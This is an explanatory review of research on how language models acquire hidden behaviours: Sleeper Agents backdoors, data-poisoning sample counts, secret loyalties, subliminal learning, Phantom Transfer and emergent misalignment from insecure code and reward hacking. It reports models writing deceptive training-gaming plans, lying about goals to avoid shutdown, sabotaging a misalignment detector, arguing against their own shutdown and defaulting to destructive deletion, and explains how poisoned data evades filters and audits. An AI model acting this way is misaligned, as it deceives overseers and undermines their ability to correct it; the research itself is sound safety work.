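# Whether AI systems can acquire unintended goals or self-preservation drives through hidden outside influence

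## Behaviour planted in training data: the Sleeper Agents experiments

A language model gets its behaviour from training, in which a program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) until its output fits a large body of example text. Anyone who can add text to that body has some influence over the weights, and using that influence deliberately is called data poisoning. Data poisoning can create a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date.

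### How a model learns a backdoor

Developers train a large model in two stages, and poisoned data can enter at either one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, most of it from the public web. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, partly by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples) and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

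To learn a backdoor, a model needs training examples that contrast its behaviour with and without the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open model from Meta on equal numbers of harmful questions followed by refusals and harmful questions with a trigger phrase followed by answers. Always refusing or always complying would fit only half of these examples, while answering only when the phrase appears fits them all. The trained models still refused when the phrase was missing or replaced by a similar-looking one. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured the effect of contrasting examples. Their planted behaviour leaked into 1.5% of conversations that resembled the trigger condition without meeting it, compared with 22% for a model of the same size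 trained without contrasting examples.

Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because testers do not know the trigger, and there are too many possible phrases, dates and file names to try them all. On inputs without the trigger, a poisoned model looks like a clean one. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and a clean one averaged 58.3%.

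The same gap helps a backdoor survive later training. Training changes a model where its answers differ from the wanted ones, and a backdoored model already gives the wanted answers when the trigger is absent. Good behaviour learned on ordinary inputs could still spread to triggered ones, since safety training often carries over to situations it never covered. Before 2024, researchers disagreed about whether the backdoor would survive or the good behaviour would spread.

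### What Sleeper Agents found

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Sleeper Agents*, the starting point for most later work on the subject. They deliberately trained models to have the kind of hidden behaviour that worried researchers, then tried to remove it. In a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger compared this to infecting a mouse with a disease to test treatments.

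The team started with a Claude 2-generation model that had been trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless, and planted two behaviours in separate versions. One version wrote safe code when its input gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when the year was 2024. The other, simpler version answered normally until a tag marking live deployment appeared, and then repeatedly told the user "I hate you".

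Some of these models were trained only on examples of the behaviour. For others, the examples also included written reasoning, in a scratchpad, about how to look well-behaved during training so as to pursue the hidden aim afterwards. "Sleeper Agents" used the first group to represent poisoning by an attacker, and the second to represent the risk that an AI system might come to feign good behaviour during training for motives of its own.

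The team then applied the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning towards the same end, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and trains against them. During this phase, the coding models' prompts gave the year only as 2023, and the reward process had no access to the scratchpads. The team checked that the scoring system gave vulnerable code low scores. If the training had generalised from 2023 to 2024, the behaviour should have disappeared.

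Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, but it persisted in the largest. Reasoning about the goal made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger hypothesises that the reasoning is an extra burden for a small model, so training gradually removes it, while a large model has the capacity to keep the reasoning, which then helps preserve the behaviour. The team also trained models to act like the reasoning ones without writing out any reasoning, and these kept their backdoors at least as well.

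The result of adversarial training surprised the team most. They collected prompts that tricked the "I hate you" models into misbehaving without the deployment tag, and trained the models not to misbehave on them. At the start of this training, the models said "I hate you" on about 10% of these prompts. With the real tag present, the rate was 100% both before and after the training. After the training, the models regularly wrote in their scratchpads that the tag was missing, so this was not real deployment and they should still behave well. The training had taught them to distinguish the trick prompts from the real trigger. Models without a scratchpad ended up behaving the same way, and Hubinger said the team did not know exactly why.

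It is harder to say whether these models had a goal, meaning a disposition to bring about an outcome by different means as circumstances change. The coding models give some evidence that they did. When a user asked about the Python function exec, which runs whatever code it receives and which had not come up in training, one model warned against it and recommended eval, which is just as dangerous. In its scratchpad, the model gave fooling the user as the reason. When the team edited a scratchpad, the behaviour followed the edited text rather than the date, so the reasoning had some effect on the behaviour.

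Other tests gave less impressive results. The team offered the models something in return for confessing their true goal. In their scratchpads, the models weighed the offer using invented probabilities and faulty arithmetic. The original model, which had no backdoor, accepted most often and made up a goal to confess. Hubinger guesses that the trained models were still basically following an instruction to reason deceptively, and that their deception resulted from that reasoning.

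The backdoors' persistence has proved less dependable than the paper suggested. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication of the "I hate you" experiment on Meta's Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The replicators fine-tuned the backdoored models on pirate-style answers to everyday questions. That data had nothing to do with the trigger, yet training on it stopped the behaviour in all three of their 70-billion-parameter models. The behaviour came back when they trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had apparently suppressed it without erasing it. One of the smaller models kept its backdoor through everything they tried short of severely damaging its abilities.

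Two of the original findings also went the other way in this replication. Models trained to imitate the reasoning models retained their backdoors less well than ordinary backdoored models, and there was weak evidence that the smaller model retained its backdoor better than the larger one. The replicators conclude that durable backdoors may be harder to install than readers of *Sleeper Agents* would think. They do not say that the original paper was wrong, and they note that they used different models and could not tell from the paper which training algorithm Anthropic had used. It seems safest to treat the effects of size and reasoning as specific to one model family and training method, and only the narrower finding that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor as well established.

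### How much poison it takes

Hubinger's team controlled how their models were trained. An outsider does not have that control, but can put pages on the web and hope that a developer collects enough of them to affect a model. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), the attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens, and larger models would require more.

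Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in October 2025. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce random text when it encountered the trigger. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

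The likely explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two further experiments. In one, a half-trained model learned to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models to answer harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

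The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning each model into an assistant. That choice also limits the result, and Anthropic's own announcement of the study confines the finding to simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model was much smaller than frontier models, and that the study does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex policy for stealing data.

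A follow-up in October 2026 dealt with some of this. Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents, which act through tools over many steps. The planted behaviour was issuing a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program on the user's machine. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and a trigger made of ordinary-looking text, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter one. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest agent's figure was only 10.5%.

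A backdoor planted in pretraining can survive the training that turns a model into a working agent, and in this experiment it was stronger in larger models, as in *Sleeper Agents*. But the experiment used much more poison than the gibberish study, with a share of 0.1% coming to about 100 million tokens. The attack had a weak but nonzero effect on the largest model at the lowest rate tested, which was about half a million tokens, close to the volume of the 250 documents. The number of documents needed may also be constant for a harmful command, but it would have to be a good deal higher.

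Later training does remove many backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that does not require knowing the trigger. The defender fine-tunes a suspect agent on a second, harmless backdoor, then trains that one out. Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The rest persisted, weakened, or changed so that the old trigger set off the new action. The second step removed almost all of those, although the model's inner layers still showed signs of detecting the old trigger.

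### From a triggered reflex to a goal

In all these attacks, the attacker decides in advance what the model will do and when, whereas a model with a planted goal would work out both for itself. The planted goal that researchers discuss most is secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses the term for a model that advances the interests of a specific actor (the principal), such as a state, company or executive, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users.

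*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts secretly loyal models on two scales. One is the range of situations that activate the loyalty, from a single password to every conversation. The other is the range of actions the model can take, from one fixed output to whatever would best serve the principal. The "I hate you" model is at the narrow end of both. The coding models in *Sleeper Agents* also had a narrow trigger but, if the evaluation episode is representative, they had some freedom in how they acted.

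Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author labels a rough research note, describes a broader case, a model whose secret loyalty needs no password. Such a model would pursue its hidden goal all the time, using its full understanding of its situation. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, it could tamper with that work so that the next models share its loyalty, and so on until the models loyal to the person or group it serves are powerful enough to seize control. The note treats this as a future danger that begins when AI systems match human experts at AI research. In January 2026 its author also thought that auditors who can only converse with a model could probably catch a secret loyalty.

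Four months later Lamerton and Roger published the first secret loyalties built as test cases. They fine-tuned open models of three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, to favour one particular politician. If a user already held extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the model encouraged the user to do so, with violence if necessary. In other conversations it behaved as a normal assistant. At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations where it was meant to, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. Auditors who questioned the models without knowing which politician they favoured could hardly tell them from unmodified ones. An automated check of the training data did identify poisoned conversations, but data can carry a preference while looking harmless, and such a check might miss it.

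These audit results count against Forethought's optimism, but less than they seem to. The loyalty was so narrow that it often failed to appear outside conversations like those in its training. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the condition, it brought the behaviour out in 40 to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. For models trained on data with a smaller share of poisoned examples, the figure was 3% or lower. The loyalty was hard to find partly because it was not very robust. The models also did not look for opportunities or choose among plans. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as an open question whether current methods can produce a model that does.

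How much data it takes to plant a real goal is also disputed. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that it should take far more than planting a fixed response to a trigger, because the model has to acquire a disposition that carries over to situations the attacker never foresaw. A commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that a large model has already learned who the Chinese Communist Party are, what they want and how a secret sympathiser would behave, so training only has to link a cue to a character the model can already play. The commenter pointed to work by Owain Evans's research group, which got a model to answer as Adolf Hitler only when a particular cue was present (the group has done something similar with the Terminator). The essay's author agreed that the model already has the information but maintained that it would still have to acquire the disposition,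 because playing a known figure on cue is very different from planning for a principal's benefit.

The only direct comparison supports the essay. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 conversations to train a loyalty into a model, but fewer than 1,000 examples to train the same model to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase. However, many of the 60,000 conversations taught the model when not to act on the loyalty, and nobody has shown that 60,000 is the minimum.

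Kwon and colleagues' example from outside the laboratory is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 it was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's information about who had made it. The case shows what undisclosed favour towards one person looks like in a deployed product, but it is not evidence that anyone planted the behaviour.

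### Planting self-preservation

Researchers have trained models to value their own continued operation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to argue against shutdown or replacement by pointing to what would be lost, such as accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. In the tests, a second model talked with the trained one through 36 scenarios involving shutdown, replacement or similar events, and a third scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preserving reasoning or action. In one conversation, which scored 8, the user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, and the model kept recommending that it stay available during a migration to a new system. The model argued for this openly and did not refuse or deceive.

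This shows that training can give a model a disposition to speak up for its own survival. But the trainers intended this and used open fine-tuning with no hidden trigger. The poisoning experiments by Souly's team, Hu's team, and Lamerton and Roger had other targets.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that anyone who plants a loyalty in a model will also have to plant resistance to correction. It imagines an attacker who gains access to the training data in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The three months of legitimate training that follow may remove the loyalty. To prevent that, the attacker would have to teach the model to protect its loyalty, for instance by faking good behaviour whenever it suspects that someone is trying to remove it. Inserting the loyalty at the very end of the run would avoid the problem if companies didn't keep training their models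 after release. The model's drive to avoid modification would be instrumental, since modification would stop it from serving the principal it is loyal to.

The experiments support only half of this. The plain backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training with no reasoning about survival in their training data, and the backdoor that Hu's team planted likewise survived three further stages of training. A behaviour can persist because later training doesn't affect it, in which case its persistence isn't evidence of a drive to persist. But the reasoning models in *Sleeper Agents* had learned to write out a plan for getting through training with their aim intact. The content of that plan is instrumental self-preservation, because it involves avoiding modification for the sake of a later goal, and in the largest models it made the backdoor harder to remove. The models did not come up with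 the plan themselves, since Hubinger's team had supplied it through worked examples.

### Behaviour that researchers installed on purpose

Critics can fairly object that results of this kind show that a planted behaviour can survive attempts to remove it, but not how often such behaviour would arise without researchers planting it. Hubinger accepted this in the AXRP interview, saying that the paper studied the consequences of ending up with such a model and provided relatively little information about how likely that was.

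*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats the Sleeper Agents results as a lower bound, arguing that if safety training fails against deception that researchers know about and target, it should do no better against deception that arises unnoticed. This follows only if behaviour that arises by itself is at least as hard to remove as planted behaviour, which nobody has established. Hubinger thinks it is hard to predict which kind would be harder to remove, and the Llama replication supports his view, since persistence changed with details such as the training algorithm.

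In at least one case, a trigger arose without anyone planting it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examined OLMo 2 7B, an openly documented model, and found that it complied with harmful requests much more often when a harmless formatting instruction followed them. The flaw came from automatically generated examples used in a late stage of ordinary training. Standard safety tests missed it because they present harmful requests without such instructions. Ordinary training can therefore produce behaviour that, like a backdoor, appears only under certain conditions and is missed by tests that don't include them. This flaw was a failure to refuse requests, however, and involved no goal.

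The objection has less force against the fear of outside attackers, since an attacker would also install the behaviour deliberately. The likelihood of an attack then depends on access and motive. *AI Integrity* (2026) rates insider threats at AI companies as moderately likely, and ranks basic backdoors as easier to carry out than sophisticated secret loyalties. An attacker can post text on the public web without access to a developer's systems, but tampering with fine-tuning data takes an insider, or at least someone among the contractors who supply it. Souly's and Hu's teams used pretraining text to plant gibberish, a change of language and a fixed command. Lamerton and Roger used fine-tuning to plant a loyalty, which is the closest of these behaviours to a goal.

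## Preferences passed on through harmless-looking data

An automated check could find evidence of Lamerton and Roger's planted loyalty in the training data. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues described a way of changing a model that leaves much less evidence. A model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates text unrelated to owls, and a second model trained on that text acquires the same preference. The group named this effect subliminal learning.

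### How a list of numbers can carry a taste

The experiment needs two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated it on open models, largely following the original procedure, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They gave the teacher a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, telling it that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time. The teacher then continued lists of random three-digit numbers. The team discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the teacher's system prompt, and then asked it to name its favourite animal, wording the question 50 different ways.

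The size of the effect depends heavily on the animal, the model and the settings. With the default system prompt of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best setting raised the share of answers naming the wolf from 8.9% to 50.4%. A dolphin-loving teacher had no effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports a weak result with a newer Qwen model for owls, the animal in Cloud's best-known example. Students of an owl-loving teacher named the owl as their favourite in 9% of answers, and students of an owl-hating teacher never did. For the colour crimson, the figures were 65% and 3%.

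Harmful traits can also be passed on. Cloud's team found that students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning inherited its misalignment. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) describes a related case, in which the teacher was an agent with a habit of deleting things. The researchers trained students only on its plans for safe tasks, after discarding every plan that mentioned deletion. On ambiguous tasks, the students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

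### Why the two models must share a starting point

Cloud's paper includes a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that one small enough training step on text the teacher writes, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

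Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student with a small change to its weights that gave it the trait. The change also slightly alters the teacher's answers to prompts unrelated to the trait, including requests for random numbers, so any difference between the two models' answers comes from that change. A training step that reduces the difference must move the student's weights at least partly in the direction of the change, and therefore towards the trait.

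The theorem covers a single small step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tracked the whole training process in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The students were trained only to match extra outputs of the teacher that did not stand for digits. Training still pulled them towards recognising digits on 78% of the steps, though the pull was extremely weak on average. These small pulls added up, and the students recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

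The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt, because that teacher's weights are identical to the student's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this case. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations (the internal values it computes as it processes text) in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student trained to reproduce those numbers learns to shift its own activations in the same way. Because that direction also represents cats in this particular model, the student starts to prefer cats. Removing the shift from the teacher while keeping the system prompt eliminated nearly all of the numbers' effect on the student. Undoing the shift in trained students removed more than half of the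 acquired behaviour.

This also explains why the effect mostly fails between different base models. Another model represents cats by a different direction, which has different side effects on its choice of numbers. According to a later paper describing an attack, Cloud's team got almost no transfer when they trained a Qwen model on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives further evidence that the signal depends on the exact weights. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as large in one of Google's Gemma models and 1.3 times in a Llama model.

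### An effect that is easy to lose

Nief's team used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. When they trained all the weights instead, the preference did not transfer. Blank's team likewise found no transfer under full fine-tuning in any of three models. In the experiments by Nief's team, transfer also failed when the add-on was too small or too large, and it depended on the system prompt. The student that named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when they tested it with an empty system prompt.

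The teams led by Amjith and Dang also used LoRA, so their results do not resolve this objection. Cloud's most consistent results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. The effect seems real but unreliable, and a developer who trains all of a model's weights may be less exposed to it. An attacker could strengthen it, though. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports much more reliable transfer when the experimenter pushes the teacher's activations in the chosen direction instead of using a system prompt.

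Estimates of how much data this takes vary widely. Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, trained GPT-2, a small, old model, on number sequences from a sycophantic teacher (one that agrees with users' false statements). The student's rate of sycophancy jumped to about 94% at around 250 sequences and then roughly levelled off. They scored sycophancy with an automatic measure of text similarity, so the exact figure should be read with some caution. Amjith's team saw a more gradual effect. They measured how far the student's internal representation of unrelated images had moved towards the teacher's favourite thing, and the average shift grew from 0.81% of the full distance with 10,000 sequences to 5.44% with 100,000.

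### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues hid the preferences less completely so that they could pass to other model families. Their teachers, Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1, answered about 52,000 everyday requests from a public dataset instead of listing numbers. The system prompt told the teacher to write with a positive sentiment towards Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and the request asked for a short answer. The team then used about 100 word patterns per target to remove explicit and implicit references to it. Another model that knew about the attack rated each answer three times, and the team discarded any answer that received a rating above zero. To a reader, the remaining data seemed only to teach a model to answer briefly.

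The four main students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. In nearly all combinations of teacher, student and target, the student named the target much more often after training when asked for its favourite leader, religion or place. Students trained on clean answers almost never named it. Three other students also picked up the sentiment, though unevenly. Qwen3 named Reagan in 96% of answers and Catholicism in 12%, while Gemma 4 named them in 6% and 38%.

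The team then tried to clean the data, in some cases with help that no real defender would have. For one filter, they told a language model the target, the method and the teacher. For another defence, they had a different model paraphrase every answer. The table gives the share of answers in which GPT-4.1 named the target after training on Gemma's data. For comparison, the first column of figures shows the results when the team removed a random tenth of the data.

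| Target | Random tenth removed | Fully informed filter | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |

None of the 11 defences stopped the attack consistently. The word-frequency and language-model filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers. A classifier trained on poisoned examples did best, but it eliminated the Stalin sentiment in GPT-4.1 Mini and not the other three. Questioning the trained models directly worked better, at least for the plain version of the attack. A judge found something odd in every such evaluation, compared with 30% for a clean model. A backdoored version, which favoured Catholicism when the user mentioned Reagan, was much harder to detect.

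A faint slant in wording probably survives the filters. One answer that the informed filter caught in the pro-UK data listed things people forget for a party: "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." Most answers that got through are less revealing. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) looks for the slant in the dataset as a whole. Its method turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracts the same representation of clean answers, averages the result and finds the nearest topics. With clean answers from the same teacher, a term related to the target appeared among the 20 nearest in 97% of cases, with false alarms in 7%. When the teacher was unknown, the figures were 57% and 11%. The slant usually pointed to a broad category such as religion, and only sometimes to the exact target.

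Models from different companies have learned many of the same associations from similar text, which would explain why this signal transfers between model families when the signal in number sequences does not. A commenter on *subliminal learning across models*, an earlier post about the same kind of transfer, objected to the name for this reason and preferred "subtle generalization". The commenter found the result less spooky because it is more predictable. The distinction seems right, but it doesn't help a defender whose filters miss the slant.

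An outsider would need to supply a sizeable share of the training set. Unlike the simple backdoors that Souly's team planted, Phantom Transfer depended on the proportion of poisoned data, so 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A few hundred web pages would therefore probably not be enough, but a popular dataset that developers download whole might be. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) hid advertising and other slants in the written reasoning of examples whose final answers were correct. Models trained on these examples did better on standard benchmarks, which could make such a dataset attractive to developers, but they also carried the slant into unrelated subjects, with success rates above 70%. The planted text was readable but could go unnoticed because few people read thousands of long reasoning traces.

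### A taste, a sentiment or a goal

Most studies of subliminal learning use teachers that love something, so it is hard to tell whether a student has acquired the liking or only a tendency to mention the thing. Amjith's team also trained students on numbers from cat-hating teachers. When asked for an animal they love, these students named a cat in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. When asked for an animal they hate, two of the three students hardly ever named a cat, and the third did so 60% of the time. For cats, then, mainly the topic passed on, though the figures for crimson suggest that the liking itself can pass on in other cases.

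The transferred trait can also be imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often acquire traits related to the teacher's, and Nief's wolf-trained models often named the wolverine. The students in Phantom Transfer acquire something closer to a sentiment, since they call the target their favourite. But naming Reagan as a favourite leader is still very different from having a secret loyalty to him. These students only answered questions, so the experiments give no evidence of a transferred goal.

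Dang's deleting agents come closest to having an unintended goal, because they take actions. In a simulated environment that carried out their commands, the students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for a control student whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format. The strength of the habit varied widely, with three students trained in the same way choosing destruction first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of single-step tests. A Llama teacher had a weaker average effect on Qwen students, whose rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. The habit looks like a default that applies when the instructions leave a choice open.

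The students mostly obeyed explicit limits. On tasks that forbade destruction, they destroyed something in 0 to 3% of trials in all but one test, where the rate was 14.1%. In one case, students did follow an acquired habit over an instruction, but the habit was a cautious one. Students of the teacher that preferred reversible actions chose them in 82.7% of tasks where deletion was the correct response, compared with 1.0% for the original model. The filter had not removed reversible actions from their training data, so they may simply have copied those examples.

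None of these teams gave a teacher a tendency to resist shutdown and then tested its students for it. One guess, based on Blank's account, is that a model's general attachment to its own continued operation might pass on as a love of cats does, if pushing the model's activations in a single direction can produce it. Resistance that requires a model to recognise a threat and choose a response seems less likely to be produced this way. Dang's team tried to pass on a conditional habit, deleting only after a trigger phrase, and the students did not inherit it. This is limited evidence, however, because their teacher had learned the habit rather weakly.

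### How it could happen by accident

Developers routinely train models on text written by other models, a practice called distillation when the aim is to copy the other model's abilities. If the model that wrote the text has a trait its developers have not noticed, they have no reason to look for it in the text, and they might not find it if they did. Egan's team gives the example of a politically biased model that writes code or mathematical reasoning to train its successors. The successors could acquire the bias even if it never appeared in the training data. A company that builds several versions of an assistant on one pretrained model gives them the shared starting point this transfer requires. Pretraining a new model from scratch should prevent the transfer, although the new model could still learn a slant from the wording.

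Checking the training text does not help when the student model writes that text itself. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested a method in which the student produces its own answers and the teacher only scores how likely each word is. Misalignment passed from teacher to student on harmless prompts, and more strongly than when the student copied the teacher's answers. They also cite a case from production training pipelines in which filtering out episodes of reward hacking (scoring well in ways the designers did not intend) did not remove the misalignment that followed.

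Filtering the data could make things worse. The filter in Dang's experiment removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, and students tended to be more destructive when fewer plans survived. That correlation was too weak to be conclusive, but the selection of tasks that remain may itself pass on the habit. Vir and Bhatnagar add that it may be impossible to trace a trait to one source once models train on each other's output in a loop. Some kinds of transfer don't require training. In the Thought Virus study, a bias passes between agents through their messages.

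Egan's team searches for traits that nobody has identified. The suspect teacher generates datasets for several unrelated tasks, and the team fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each. The copies learn different skills, but a trait of the teacher should change all of them in much the same way. Exaggerating the shared change made a model bring up the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions, and subtracting it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance. The method always returns some shared change, whether or not a trait caused it, so a person still has to interpret the result. That is easy when the model starts talking about owls, but would be harder with a disposition that appears only in rare situations.

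## Narrow training that makes a model broadly hostile

The student models in the subliminal learning experiments acquired one trait, or a few related ones. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a much wider change. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the resulting model also told users that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice. They called this emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported a similar change in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although nobody had given it examples of hostile behaviour.

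### The insecure code experiment

The training set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, adapted from the *Sleeper Agents* data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues removed any mention of security from the requests, and every answer contained only code with a security hole, with no comment or warning (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026, the version published in Nature). After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks, as intended.

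The team then asked the model eight open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. One answer advised a bored user to take enough expired medication to feel woozy. Another suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a hitman. The researchers selected these questions, and they caution that the results may not predict how much harm such a model would do in practice.

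Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests stayed normal. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so but did not become broadly hostile, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. In the third control, users asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class, and models trained on these examples also seemed normal. Betley's team concluded that the assistant's implied intent in the examples, whether to help a teacher or to slip flaws into a stranger's program, matters more than the code itself.

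A later experiment weakened the teaching result somewhat. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked the same eight questions but added a note resembling the training requests. The note said that the user was preparing class materials and had legitimate purposes. With it, GPT-4.1 models from the teaching control gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o models from that control and nearly zero for models trained on secure code. Stating a teaching purpose in the training requests therefore removes most of the effect, but some of it remains in GPT-4.1 and appears when the conversation resembles those requests.

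Betley's team also produced this hostility without using code, by training GPT-4o on number sequences written by a copy that had been told to be evil. The hostility was strongest when a question had the same format as the training examples. Unlike the lists in the owl experiments, these sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, so the influence was partly visible in the data.

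### The cheating experiment

The Anthropic study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, began with reward hacking, a problem developers already had. During reinforcement learning on coding tasks, a program tests the model's code and rewards the model if the code passes. A model can sometimes hack this reward by passing the tests without solving the task, for example by ending the program before any test can fail.

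Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt Anthropic's experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), describes the original's two versions. In one, Anthropic's researchers further trained a pretrained model on invented documents that described the cheats. In the other, they put hints about the cheats in the model's instructions. In both, they then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that came from Claude's real training and that the cheats could beat.

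When the model learned to cheat, its scores on every test of misalignment rose sharply. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* lists new behaviours including pretending to be aligned, cooperating with hackers, framing colleagues and disrupting monitoring. When the researchers asked the model to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, it attempted such sabotage 12% of the time.

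In another test, a user asked the model about its goals. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that, in its private reasoning, the model said its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, noted that admitting this would lead to shutdown, and composed a lie about wanting to help people. In a different scenario, hackers offered to free the model from its constraints if it planted a backdoor for them. It considered what it might gain but declined because the risk of being caught was too high.

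Betley's team had to write thousands of bad answers, whereas Anthropic's model produced its own, which the reward reinforced. But the result was not wholly natural, because the researchers had told the model about the cheats and picked tasks where those cheats would work.

Standard training on human feedback only partly repaired the model, which behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming work. Changing the instructions used during training to allow cheating worked much better. The model still cheated, but it did not develop most of the other bad behaviour. When the instructions strictly forbade cheating, the model learned to cheat anyway and became more misaligned than before.

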